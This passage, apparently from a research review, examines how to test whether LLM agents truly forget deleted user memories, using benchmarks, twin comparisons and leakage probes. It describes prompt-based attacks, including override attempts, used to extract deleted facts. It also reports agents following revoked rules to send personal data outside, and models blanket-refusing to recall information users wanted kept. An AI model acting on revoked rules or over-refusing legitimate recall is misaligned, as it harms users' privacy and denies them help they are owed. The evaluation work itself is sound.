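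In both of those studies, software carried out the deletion. Many users would simply tell the assistant to forget something, and it would then have to work out which entries to remove. Xie and colleagues test this in their benchmark, BEMULA, which contains 50 synthetic dialogues of up to 3,500 turns and 135 requests to forget. The testers never issue a delete command themselves. The requests are of six types:

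| Type | Example of what the user wants forgotten |
|---|---|
| Factual | A medical examination in December 2024 |
| Compositional | A study plan and a cycling route, in one request |
| Semantic | All financial information |
| Inferential | How long the user has lived at an address, which the dialogue implies but never states |
| Temporal | Everything from around June 2024 |
| Replacement | Old restaurant preferences, with Italian food as the new one |

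The agent then answers five suites of questions. The retention questions check whether it knows the target in a control dialogue with no request to forget. The efficacy questions use the same wording after such a request, when the agent should report that the information is unavailable. The preservation questions ask about three facts that no request covered. The attack questions ask for the target again in five ways, including indirect questions, yes-or-no guesses and attempts to override the request.

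The relearning questions test whether the agent remembers a new fact the user states, of the same type as the deleted one. The name is misleading for readers who know the unlearning literature, where relearning means that supposedly lost content comes back. In one dialogue, the user asks the agent to forget a plan to study critical care nursing and later mentions a possible degree in nurse anaesthesia. A good score shows that the agent can still learn about the user's education, but it doesn't show whether the old plan would return.

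Xie and colleagues combine most results with the result of the same question in the control dialogue:

z̃_i = z_i ∧ c_i

Here z_i is 1 if the agent handles question i correctly after the request, and c_i is 1 if the control dialogue shows that the question was a fair test. An efficacy question is a fair test if the agent could state the fact when nobody had asked it to forget. The combined result z̃_i is 1 only if both z_i and c_i are 1. Relearning questions don't need this control.

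The overall score multiplies two geometric means, one for forgetting and one for remaining useful:

Score = √(efficacy × attack robustness) × √(preservation × relearning)

LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the best score, 31%. Its rates were 40.6% for efficacy, 35.7% for attack robustness, 74.0% for preservation and 89.5% for relearning. The two square roots are therefore about 0.38 and 0.81, and their product is about 0.31. An agent that wiped its whole store would score zero, however well it had forgotten the target, because its preservation rate would be zero.

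Xie and colleagues also report the share of requests on which the agent gets everything right, including all three preservation questions for that dialogue. They tested six memory systems, as well as models given the entire conversation in the prompt, using up to three underlying models. No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

### Why the requests failed

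Most of the memory systems had no way to act on the request. A simple retrieval system only adds entries. LightMem updates and merges entries offline, too late for the test, and SimpleMem never edits its notes after writing them. Mem0 can delete entries, but only when its own comparison of new and old facts triggers a deletion. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model, Mem0 recalled 90% of the targets in the control dialogues and received credit for forgetting only 8.5%. Its wrong answers usually stated the fact outright.

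LangMem was the only system that could remove entries during a conversation, and Xie and colleagues had to switch that function on. It could remove only the entries that its search retrieved, and removal worked less well in longer dialogues. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem's efficacy fell from 67% in the shortest fifth of the dialogues to 22% in the longest fifth.

LangMem also deleted too much. With the same model, it removed a street address that no request had mentioned, and its preservation rate was only 20%. Over-deletion may not fully explain the low rate, because a preservation question earns credit only if the agent also answers it in the control dialogue, where LangMem recalled only half of the targets. Facts it never stored therefore lower the rate just as wrongly deleted facts do.

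When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the whole conversation in its prompt, there was no memory store to delete from, so the model could only follow the instruction to forget. Its efficacy of 53.6% was the highest in the study, but its preservation rate was 46%, mostly because of the blanket refusals described earlier. The request apparently led the model to deny having information about the user, including facts the user wanted it to keep.

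Replacement requests seemed to go much better. With the two stronger models, every system handled at least 62% of the efficacy questions correctly, typically by giving the new value. But no system scored above 30.5% on the attack questions designed to elicit the old value. An assistant that correctly answers "Italian" can still have the earlier preferences stored, so asking for the current value is a poor test of whether it has deleted the previous one.

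An agent earns credit only if the attack obtains the fact in the control dialogue and fails to obtain it after the request to forget. If the attack fails in both, perhaps because the model refuses all such prompts, the agent earns nothing. An attack robustness of 35.7% therefore does not mean that the attacks obtained the fact in the remaining 64.3% of cases. GPT-5.6-Luna with the full conversation in its prompt scored only 9.7% against attempts to override the request. Xie and colleagues infer that the override cancelled the instruction to forget. That is plausible, but the score would also be low if the model had resisted the override in both dialogues, as GPT-4o-mini did in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

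### Why the headline figures differ

The main figures from the three studies were 68%, about 20% and at most 1.5%, and the last is the worst result for the systems involved.

| Study | How the deletion happened | What the agent could still use | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues | Software deleted the source record | A word-for-word summary | 68% of codes recovered |
| Chen and colleagues | Software cleaned the raw text | A summary written by a model | About 20% of strings recovered |
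| Xie and colleagues | The user asked in conversation | Often the original record as well | At most 1.5% of requests passed |

The gap between 68% and 20% comes mainly from the summaries. One experiment guaranteed that the deleted text would survive in the summary, and the other used a model that usually left it out. An agent's own figure will depend on how much its summaries preserve, so neither of these is an estimate for agents in general.

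The 1.5% is a pass rate, so it does not mean that 98.5% of the secrets leaked. To pass a request about a single fact, an agent must get all eleven questions right: one each for retention, efficacy and relearning, three for preservation, and five attacks. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would pass only 31% of requests. This strict rule cannot explain the whole result, though, because no system exceeded 54% on the efficacy questions alone.

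The three figures also penalise different mistakes. Only the pass rate in BEMULA counts blanket refusals and over-deletion as failures, so an assistant could fail a request there even if no question would bring the target back.

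## Can a deleted memory steer actions without being mentioned?

Suppose the user deletes Monday's message and then asks the household assistant to arrange a collection. It replies, "I've booked Birk Carriers for Friday at ten." (Birk is also an invented firm.) A program that searches this reply for "Tarn" finds nothing, so a recall test would record a successful deletion. But the assistant may have chosen Birk because its profile of the user still lists Tarn as a firm to avoid. String-matching scores, such as the main score of Saleh and colleagues, cannot detect this influence.

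Xu and colleagues distinguish content residue, which someone can still read, from behavioural residue, which still influences decisions. A profile entry that reads "avoid Tarn" is both. The saved routine that omits Tarn from its list of firms is only behavioural residue.

### Leakage in a running session

Yao and colleagues tested both kinds of residue in 280 episodes built from three existing sets of agent tasks. The 100 episodes from LongMemEval use personal facts from the agent's memory store, and the 100 from ToolSandbox use identifiers from a tool's output. The other 80, from AgentDojo, cover Slack, office work, banking and travel.

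In each episode, the agent first works without the target. It then receives the target and uses it in an answer, and sometimes also in a summary or a planned tool call. The session continues for 12 turns after the target arrives. The agent then gets a new task, such as scheduling an appointment near the user's home.

The researchers copied the agent's state before applying each forgetting method, so differences between the methods cannot come from different histories. They reran the whole episode without the target to create the never-exposed twin. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature zero. An episode counts as a leak if the target appears in the final answer, in a tool call or in anything the agent writes to memory. The last column measures how far the agent's actions are from the twin's, as explained below.

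| Way of forgetting | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Distance from twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 |
| Delete the stored record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 0.39 |
| Remove the source text only | 84% | 94% | 39% | 0.33 |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Redact the target's wording and rebuild the session | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.39 |
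| Replay from just before the target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Never-exposed twin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

Deleting the stored record made no difference because the target was already in the session's context. The same situation arises when a user deletes a memory and continues the same conversation. The result doesn't show what would happen in a new conversation, where the agent would start with only its memory store.

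In ToolSandbox, 98% of the leaks after record deletion went through tool arguments that determine where something is sent. A tester who read only the agent's replies could have missed them. When the agent was blocked from passing identifiers to tools, the target still leaked through free text in 92–100% of episodes.

Removing only the source text worked if the agent had not yet written anything from it. Once the agent had written an answer, a plan and a summary, leakage rose to between 33% and 97%, depending on the suite. The low AgentDojo figure in the table, 39%, seems to be specific to Llama. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B leaked in at least 92% of the same episodes.

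Replay matched the twin while recomputing an average of 133 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,235 for a full restart and 202 for a restart that reused the cached text from before the target. The reduction from 202 to 133 depended on the experimenters knowing which later turns were unrelated to the target.

### Six probes for each state

Telling the agent to forget cut leakage from 86% to 38% on LongMemEval. With the same instruction, leakage was zero on AgentDojo, but the task there never gave the agent a reason to use the memory it was told to forget, so this result doesn't show that the instruction worked.

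Yao and colleagues therefore tried six probes on the same state in 30 episodes from each suite. They repeated the task, asked for the target directly, prompted the agent to think aloud, asked what it had been told to forget, asked it to list what it knew, and gave it a sentence to complete. At least one probe revealed the target in every episode where the agent had been told to forget. Asking what it had been told to forget was enough by itself in 87–100% of episodes.

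The instruction named the target, so the agent may have answered that question from the instruction rather than from the older text. From the user's point of view, the information was disclosed either way.

After the researchers removed only the source text, the six probes recovered the target in 73–97% of episodes. They recovered nothing from the replayed agents or the twins.

### Choosing between two providers

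Yao and colleagues measured influence through the agent's choices instead of searching for strings. They wrote 30 episodes in which a user rules out one of two nearly equivalent providers and later revokes that preference. The agent must then pick a provider. It makes each choice twice, with the options in opposite orders, so that a habit of picking the first option does not look like avoidance. The score is the share of choices in which the agent avoids the provider the user had ruled out.

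| Way of forgetting | Avoids the provider | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Delete the stored record | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Redact the target's wording and rebuild the session | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Remove the source text only | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Replay from just before the target | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Never-exposed twin | 0.32 | (zero point) |

The residue is the avoidance rate after deletion minus the twin's rate:

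1.00 − 0.32 = 0.68

No agent stated the revoked reason in any trial, so a string search for it would have given every method in the table a perfect score. With the agents that forgot nothing as the kept arm, removing the source text still left (0.80 − 0.32)/(1.00 − 0.32), or 71%, of the preference's effect.

The twins avoided the excluded provider only 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an agent with no preference between two similar providers, so they tended to favour it. Assuming a zero point of 0.50 would have given a residue of 0.50 after record deletion and a score of −0.18 for a perfect deletion, as if the agent had developed a liking for the provider. A zero point of 0, which suits a random string, would have made a perfect deletion appear to leave a residue of 0.32. The twin's rate depends on the model, the two providers and the wording, so a tester has to measure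 it again when any of these changes.

A score of 1.00 is also the maximum, so it doesn't show how strong the preference is. A deletion might weaken the preference without changing any choices, because even a weak preference can decide between two similar firms. A tester could check for this by making the excluded firm gradually cheaper. If the assistant books Tarn only at a 40% discount with its memory intact, but at 10% after the deletion, then the deletion had some effect that the simple choice didn't show.

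In a variant of the test, Yao and colleagues added the excluded brand's name to the list of strings to redact. Redacting it everywhere, including in the agent's own summary, lowered the avoidance rate to 0.35. Redacting it only in the source left the rate at 0.80. They conclude that redaction works only if it covers every derived record and someone knows the exact string in advance. Preferences tend to fail both conditions because the model paraphrases them in its notes.

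The drop to 0.35 is weaker evidence of complete removal than it looks, because the result would be compatible with a remaining effect of up to about 20 percentage points if the 60 choices in each group were independent.

Replay's exact match with the twin is less surprising, because the proof guarantees it when the model is deterministic. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.7. With the same random seeds, replay reproduced the twin's output token for token in all 450 draws, while redacting and rebuilding did so in 1%. With different seeds, replayed agents differed from the twins on four measures of behaviour no more than the twins' samples differed from each other. The researchers acknowledge that this does not establish equivalence, but one of the same measures did detect a difference for redaction.

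### Actions that reveal over-deletion

Counterfactual action distance measures how much an agent's action differs from its twin's in the same situation. It combines whether the two chose different tools with how much the details they passed to the tools differ. A distance of zero means that both took the same action.

Suppose the twin books Tarn for Friday. An assistant that still follows the deleted rule books Birk for Friday, using the same tool with a different firm. An assistant that has lost both the rule and the sofa's delivery date asks the user for the date instead of booking. Both differ from the twin, but only the assistant that booked Birk shows residue, while the other has forgotten too much.

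The distance alone cannot distinguish these failures, so a tester should read it together with the leakage rate. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, removing the source and everything derived from it stopped all leakage but left the agent at a distance of 0.22 from its twin, because it now lacked summaries and plans that the twin had. Redacting and rebuilding also stopped leaks of the target's wording, but left the agent slightly further from its twin (0.39) than making no attempt to forget (0.37).

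Removing only the target's own tokens from the key-value cache did even worse. Over 30 episodes per suite, the target leaked in 13–93% of episodes, and the average distance was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for no forgetting in the same sample. The model had computed the neighbouring parts of the cache while attending to the target, so they still carried information about it. Removing the tokens also damaged context the model needed for other work.

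Coding agents can react to gaps left by deletion in ways that resemble a hidden influence. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), deleting individual tokens from an agent's history left fragments that the agent sometimes mistook for corruption in the code repository and tried to repair. With 75% of the tokens deleted, runs of one agent, Mini-SWE-agent, became 49% longer. A single user's deletion request would remove far less. Still, strange behaviour after a deletion may come from the gap it left, and a tester who sees only the behaviour could mistake it for the influence of the deleted memory.

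### Past tasks as examples

Many agents also save records of tasks they have completed and put the most similar ones into the prompt as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents: one that queries health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that classifies attacks on networks. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call the experience-following property. A record can therefore shape an action even if nothing in it reads like an instruction.

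Mistakes spread in the same way. An agent retrieves a flawed example, imitates it and saves the result, which becomes another flawed example. The health-records agent answered 16.9% of queries correctly with a fixed set of 100 examples, but only 13.0% when it saved everything it did. When it saved only the results that matched the known answers, its accuracy rose to 38.9%.

Deleting examples can raise or lower an agent's accuracy. Removing those that had led to poor results raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% when the software judged results against the known answers. A similar deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged the results.

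These deletions aimed to improve performance, and Xu and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether a chosen target's influence had gone. Still, the results suggest how to run such a test. If an agent imitated a record before someone deleted it, the imitations may still be in the store, so a tester should search for them there. The tester should also use tasks that closely resemble the one in the deleted record, since its influence is strongest on those.

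Overall accuracy is too coarse to show whether a deleted memory still influences an agent. When Xiong and colleagues removed examples that the health-records agent seldom retrieved, its store shrank from 1,012 records to 302, but its accuracy barely changed, from 38.9% to 39.0%. Some of the deleted records may have affected particular answers without changing overall accuracy, and others may have had near-duplicates that remained in the store.

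### Building a test for a preference

The provider test adapts easily to the courier rule. The tester creates assistants in all three arms and asks each to choose between Tarn and Birk at the same price and speed, listing the couriers in both orders. The options should be close enough that a small influence changes the choice. If Tarn cost twice as much, the twins would avoid it too, and the test could not detect any influence from the deleted memory.

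Small effects take many trials to detect. A tester would need about 360 independent choices in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in avoidance from 32% to 42%. With 60 choices per arm, the rise would have to be about 25 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected.

The direction of the effect can depend on what the user wants. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a test whose options differ only in whether they rely on a preference the user has withdrawn. It counts the option that avoids the preference as correct. It argues for labelling the withdrawn preference instead of deleting it, because an agent cannot recognise paraphrases of a preference it has deleted.

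That standard makes sense for a user who wants the assistant to stop acting on an old preference, but not for one who wants the preference erased, because a twin that was never exposed to the preference would sometimes choose the same option by chance. If the assistant never chooses it, it still retains information about what the user withdrew. By the same reasoning, an assistant that books Tarn more often than its twin may hold a note that the user no longer objects to the firm. A deletion test should therefore count departures from the twin's behaviour in either direction.

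An agent can do worse with outdated preferences in its memory than with no memory at all. In *TEPA* (2026), an agent that only ever added entries to its memory succeeded in 14% of cases after users reversed their preferences, compared with 84% for an agent with no memory. The old entries still matched the topic of the new request, so the search kept retrieving them.

### Testing procedures and plans

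Agents may learn procedures as well as preferences. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that recent systems distil many past episodes into general lessons and keep rewriting them. Such a lesson may retain none of the original wording.

To test whether a deleted memory still steers actions, a tester can first teach the assistant an arbitrary habit, such as splitting any delivery worth more than £200 into two bookings. Few agents would do this unprompted, so the habit serves the same purpose as a canary in a recall test. After the deletion, the tester asks for the delivery of a £300 lamp and counts the bookings. Repeating the test with less similar tasks, such as returning a parcel, would show how far the habit had spread.

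The habit should also be one the model is willing to act on. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored revoked workplace rules alongside their replacements and asked agents to choose between a safe action and an unsafe one that the old rule allowed. On two memory systems that returned the old rule, agents took the unsafe action in 43% of 1,620 trials, and the rate ranged from 15% to 60% across the nine models. Without the old rule in the prompt, they never took the unsafe action in 2,430 trials.

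The systems had marked these rules as revoked without deleting them, so the 43% measures how strongly a retrieved rule steers an agent, not how often deletion fails. The rate also varied greatly between scenarios. Agents sent personal data to outside companies in 94% of trials when an old rule allowed it, but they never deleted audit logs, even when they could see the old rule. Shen and colleagues attribute the refusals to the models' training. A deletion test based on the audit-log scenario would therefore have passed every memory system, even if it still contained the old rule.

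A deleted memory may still influence an agent through a plan made before the deletion, so the tester should test the session in progress. Suppose that on Wednesday the assistant plans to request quotes from three couriers the next day, and leaves out Tarn because of the rule. The user deletes the rule that evening. The tester should let the same session continue, with simulated tools in place of real ones, and compare its next tool calls with those of the twin. Starting a new session would discard the plan, so the test would miss the rule's influence on it. A second test in a new session would show whether the rule also survives in the store.

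### Knowing which way the memory would push

All of these tests require the tester to predict what the memory would make the agent do. That is easy for "never book Tarn" but much harder for "I've just lost my job", which could lead the agent to choose the cheapest courier, postpone a purchase or write more gently. A test that offers two couriers at the same price would detect none of these effects.

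Averages can also hide an influence that differs between agents. If the memory makes half of them 30 percentage points more likely to choose an option and the other half 30 points less likely, the overall rate stays the same. Counterfactual action distance avoids this problem because it compares each agent with its own twin and needs no predicted direction. But it detects only differences that the chosen tasks bring out, and it includes random variation between identical agents.

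If the tester plants the memory, there is a partial remedy. The tester can first run agents that kept the memory and agents that never had it on a wide range of tasks and see where they differ. Some differences will have arisen by chance, so the tester can rerun those tasks to confirm which are real and see in which direction the memory shifts behaviour. It makes sense to test the agents whose memory was deleted only after these steps. Someone investigating a real user's account cannot follow this procedure without learning what the user wanted forgotten.

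## Where does a recovered answer come from?

Suppose the household assistant still gives the gate code after the user deletes Monday's message. It might have found the code in a summary in its memory store, in the model's weights, or in a calendar invitation that it can open with a tool. Each source needs a different remedy, but the answer alone doesn't show which source the assistant used. A tester can find out by switching off these sources and asking again.

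### Turning retrieval off

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, used this method on a small model that looks facts up in a database. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." They asked about every fact in three states:

| State | Fact in the database? | Can the model search? |
|---|---|---|
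| Intact | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted, search on | No | Yes |
| Deleted, search off | No | No |

Let o be the correct answer for fact f, and let Y_on and Y_off be the model's answers after deletion with the search on and off. Raeesi and Roed define two quantities for each fact:

L(f) = 1 if Y_off = o, and 0 otherwise

R(f) = 1 if Y_on = o and Y_off ≠ o, and 0 otherwise

L is leakage from the weights, since the model has no other source when the search is off. R is retrieval-mediated correctness, meaning the model answers correctly only with the database's help. Averaged over many facts, L + R nearly equals the share of correct answers with the search on. The two differ slightly because a search can occasionally mislead the model on a question it would have answered correctly without it.

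Across 12,228 trials of each state, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights 0.11% of the time, or about 14 times. The total, L + R, depended on which other entries the database held:

| Database | Correct after deletion (L + R) |
|---|---|
| The model's original database, built from Wikipedia | 0.7% |
| Only the facts themselves | 3.7% |
| The facts under alternative names | 6.2% |
| The facts plus similar entries with different answers | 7.2% |
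| The facts plus other entries with the same answers | 13.6% |

In the last kind of database, deleting the entry for the capital of the United States left another entry, "Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C." The search software returned the closest remaining entry even when nothing matched well, so the model received the right answer from that entry. The wording of the question mattered less. Across six styles of question, the total varied only from 6.1% to 9.9%.

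The 13.6% is an average over three subjects with very different results. About 90% of the recoveries came from questions about countries, where the model's average score for overlap with the correct answer fell only from 58% to 36% after deletion. For politicians, the model recovered nothing, but it also scored almost zero with the database intact, so those trials were unlikely to detect a failed deletion.

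The 0.11% figure does not apply to ordinary models, because this 382-million-parameter model was trained to look facts up instead of storing them in its weights. Most language models are not trained this way and can memorise text that appeared only a few times in their training data. An agent built on one of them needs its own test with the memory store switched off.

### Weights and memory together

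In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose weights did hold the target. They started from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, then used three unlearning methods to remove the facts about ten of them. They asked 200 questions about those ten, first using the weights alone and then adding records from a Mem0 memory store to the prompt. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

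| Model and unlearning method | Weights only | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| Llama, KL minimisation | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 27.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, KL minimisation | 16.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen, negative preference optimisation | 21.9% | 27.5% |

Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8% and Qwen 43.6%. Adding memory raised the score in five of the six cases, and the largest increase reversed about half of the drop from unlearning.

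Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed from the weights. The source of the recovered answers is unclear, however, because the researchers also say that the memory store held no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the agent cannot have read the answers there. Memory also raised the average score on authors the models were supposed to keep, from 34.9% to 56.8%, so the extra text may have helped the models answer this kind of question in general. It may also have prompted them to use facts that the weights still held. A tester could separate these explanations by logging what the search returned for each question and repeating the test with a store that contains only unrelated records.

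Giving the agents a search tool had the opposite effect. The average score on the forgotten authors fell from 29.7% to 12.9%, but the score on the other authors also fell, from 34.9% to 17.3%. Qwen often returned an empty answer. These results look more like an agent that has stopped working properly than one that has forgotten something.

Making a channel available also doesn't ensure the agent uses it. With both memory and search available, the Qwen model unlearned by KL minimisation called the search tool for only 0.5% of the questions about forgotten authors. Its score was the lowest of the six with its weights alone, but the highest, 36.9%, with memory and search.

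Switching off one channel at a time can mislead a tester. If both a summary and the weights contain the gate code, the assistant can still answer with either one switched off, and the tester might wrongly conclude that neither contains it. If instead a note says that the code is the year the town bridge opened, and the weights hold the year, switching off either channel removes the answer, although neither contains the whole of it. To cover both cases, a tester has to try all four on/off combinations of two channels, or all eight combinations of three.

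Deleted content can also return to one channel from another. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) uses the term "backflow" for a loop in which a model regenerates deleted content from its weights and contaminates the agent again. A test can cause similar contamination if the agent saves its answers. In one experiment by Saleh and colleagues, Qwen recovered 76 deleted codes. In a new session, it produced 64 of them if it had saved nothing and all 76 if it had written its answers to the store. Two other models showed no consistent increase, but a tester should still restore the same copy of the store before each condition.

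### Does deletion leave a mark on the search index?

A deleted entry might still affect later searches even if no text about the target remains. Many vector databases link each entry to its nearest neighbours and follow these links when they search. Adding an entry changes the links around it, and deleting it does not necessarily restore them.

Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, looked for this effect in 500 invented patient records. They found a query that returned a chosen record first, deleted that record, and ran the query again. None of the five databases returned a deleted record in 270 trials. In the main database, ChromaDB, they also measured how far the average embedding of the top five results moved. The median shift was 0.152 after they deleted the chosen record and 0.041 after they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. They conclude that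 the deleted record still influenced the search.

When one of the top five results disappears, another record takes its place, so the average moves even if the index holds no trace of the deleted record. Establishing that a trace remains would require a comparison with an index that never held the record. Mukkuzhi and colleagues say they could not observe such an index in a deployed system, but they came close to building one when they rebuilt their local index from scratch without the deleted records. The rebuilt index showed the same shift of 0.152.

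They interpret this as a failure of rebuilding. It seems more likely that the shift comes mostly from the target's absence, so a never-exposed index would show it too. Their proposed repair reduces the shift to 0.0012, but by this reasoning it would make the results less like those of a never-exposed index. A tester could find out whether the old links matter by comparing searches of the deleted-from index directly with searches of the rebuilt one.

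### Secrets that other messages imply

In the three-state audit, one surviving entry was enough to give the answer. The secrets in *MemCut* are harder to trace because the agent has to combine several messages. Zhang and colleagues annotated each of their 456 secrets with three things. The disclosure, D, consists of the messages that state the secret. The evidence consists of messages that support it without stating it. A sufficient set, S, is a smallest possible combination of evidence that implies the secret. A deletion X makes the agent forget the secret if

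D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

The deletion must include the whole disclosure and a cut, which is a group of evidence messages that contains at least one from every sufficient set.

In one example, the user's company has hired a firm called Arden Advisory, and the user asks the assistant to forget that the firm belongs to the wife of the company's chief financial officer (CFO). Seven messages support the secret through four links:

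| Link | Messages that establish it |
|---|---|
| The company hired Arden | E1, a contract; E2, a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden |
| Nina Shah owns Arden | E3, a company filing; E4, her engagement letter |
| Nina is Ravi's wife | E5, a dinner they are hosting; E6, a booking for their wedding anniversary |
| Ravi is the CFO | E2 again; E7, a staff list |

Anyone who has at least one message for each link can work out the secret. For instance, E2, E3 and E5 form a sufficient set, because E2 covers two links. Deleting both messages for any one link is a cut.

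Zhang and colleagues used the assistant's software to search for messages similar to the deletion request, then had a language model choose ten of the twenty closest matches to delete. Only E1 and E3 were among the twenty. The model deleted both, but they belong to different links, so the secret could still be inferred. Irrelevant messages about an Arden Hotel and another Nina took up places in the twenty because they shared words with the request.

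When the search returned thirty messages, E2 was among them. Deleting both E1 and E2 would have broken the first link, but the model kept E2, perhaps because it looked like an ordinary note about a hire. With fifty messages to choose from, the model deleted E5 and E6, which finally broke a link.

### What the assistant's own search misses

Zhang and colleagues measured recovery after a deletion in two ways. Native recovery measures what the assistant currently reveals when it answers a question about the secret using its own search. Residual recovery measures what the same model could work out from the memory that remains. For this test, the model skips the search and receives every surviving record that comes from the evidence or the disclosure.

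The hidden-risk share is the fraction of residual recovery that native recovery fails to match:

hidden-risk share = (residual − native) / residual

These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a store that keeps every message word for word and retrieves messages individually:

| What the researchers deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery | Hidden-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100.0% | 5% |
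| The disclosure | 59.9% | 98.2% | 39% |
| The disclosure and the ten messages ranked closest to the request | 22.6% | 60.1% | 62% |
| The disclosure and ten messages chosen by the model | 10.3% | 44.3% | 77% |

In the last row, the hidden-risk share is (44.3 − 10.3)/44.3, or about 77%. The assistant gave the correct answer for about 47 of the 456 secrets, but the same model could work out about 202 when it received the surviving evidence. A tester who only asked the assistant questions would see recovery fall from 95% to 10% and might conclude that the cleanup had nearly succeeded.

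The assistant missed at least 77% of the recoverable secrets. The true share could be higher because the assistant occasionally answers correctly about a secret that the model misses when given the evidence, and these extra successes make the gap look smaller.

The pattern held across five memory designs and four models. Deleting the disclosure alone left residual recovery at 85–99%, and having the model choose ten more messages to delete lowered it to 39–76%. In all 20 combinations of design and model, the hidden-risk share was higher after this guided cleanup than before any deletion.

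Native recovery depends on the search, as a comparison of two designs shows. Both store the same text, but one retrieves individual messages and the other retrieves whole sessions. After the disclosure was deleted, residual recovery was 96–99% in both. Native recovery was 57–60% with individual messages but only 17–29% with sessions, because the three sessions that the software retrieved contained fewer pieces of evidence. The assistant that retrieved sessions appeared to have forgotten more, although its store still held enough evidence to recover almost every secret. An operator who later improved the search could bring those secrets back without adding anything to the store.

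The cleanup and the question also tend to miss the same evidence, because both rely on the assistant's search. A message that shares few words with the deletion request may survive the cleanup and then not be retrieved when someone asks about the secret. This is clearest for secrets that link several people or firms, as in the Arden example. Across the four designs that don't retrieve whole sessions, the assistants answered only 18% of questions about such secrets after the disclosure was deleted. Yet after the guided cleanup, the models could still infer 72% of these secrets from the surviving evidence. For secrets that depend on adding up several values, the cleanup left only 24% recoverable, because the search found more of the evidence.

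Deleting more of the messages the search has already found helps little. In a test on 144 secrets, deleting all twenty messages instead of ten lowered residual recovery from 52.1% to 50.7%, and almost all of the extra messages deleted were irrelevant. Letting the model choose ten messages from sixty lowered it to 39.6% and deleted slightly fewer irrelevant messages.

These percentages are not estimates for secrets in general, because Zhang and colleagues designed every secret so that other messages would imply it, and many real secrets may not be implied by other messages. Residual recovery also requires someone to know which records are evidence. A tester without annotations could put the whole store into a model's prompt if it is small enough, though the model might then miss a connection it would have found in a shorter selection.

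### When the twin can work it out too

The researchers deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it, so the evidence behind the 85–99% residual recovery came from messages about other business. A never-exposed twin would hold the same messages and could draw the same conclusion, so the recovery doesn't show that the deleted disclosure still influences the agent. Similarly, Raeesi and Roed added the neighbouring entries in their audit separately, so a database that never held the deleted fact would contain them too.

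When a twin can infer a secret from records the user chose to keep, the deleted record has no remaining influence, but the secret is still unprotected. A tester should report these two findings separately, because the first is about the deleted record and the second depends on all the records that remain.

Suppose that after the deletion, the assistant works out the gate code from the two notes about the landline in 40 of 100 trials, and its twins also do so in 40 of 100. Subtracting the twins' rate from the assistant's gives the influence of Monday's message, which is 40 − 40 = 0 percentage points. Secrecy should be measured by the assistant's full disclosure rate of 40%, because anyone who obtains the code can open the gate, however the assistant worked it out. If the assistant succeeded in 70 trials and its twins in 40, the extra 30 percentage points would be influence from the deleted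 message, perhaps through a surviving summary.

Who wrote the notes also matters. If the assistant noticed that Monday's code matched the landline and wrote the rule down itself, the note is a derived record. The twin would not have it, so it counts as residue. If the operator recorded the note's lineage, that record can show that the note was derived.

Cohen and colleagues similarly distinguish deletion as control from deletion as confidentiality. Control means a service stops using someone's data after deletion, even if other people have already seen it. Confidentiality is their name for the stricter "leave no trace" rule of Garg and colleagues. Both standards compare the service with one the person never used. Closing an account would therefore remove the landline notes too, so influence and secrecy conflict mainly when users delete some records and keep others.

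Each test in this section serves a different aim:

| Test | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Ask the assistant in a new session | Whether it currently reveals the target |
| Switch off the memory store and tools | Whether the weights supply the target |
| Give a model the surviving evidence directly | Whether the target can still be inferred |
| Compare the agent with never-exposed twins | Whether the deleted record still has influence |

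Which result matters most depends on what the user asked for. Matching the twin is enough if the user says "Delete Monday's message", which is a request about a record. But a cut is needed if the user says "Make sure nobody can get my gate code from you", because that request is about the fact itself. The assistant could show the user the two landline notes and ask which to remove, though changing the gate code might be easier.

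## Can anyone tell that the memory was once stored?

Even if the household assistant never gives the gate code after the deletion, its answers about deliveries might differ slightly from those of an assistant that never received Monday's message. Membership inference measures how reliably someone could notice such differences.

The test is a game in which an examiner questions an agent and guesses whether it once stored the target. A tester prepares one agent that received the target and then deleted it, and a twin that never received it, then flips a coin to choose which one the examiner questions. If both agents behave identically, even the best examiner is right only half the time. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a game of this kind for trained models, in which the examiner also knows the training and unlearning procedures.

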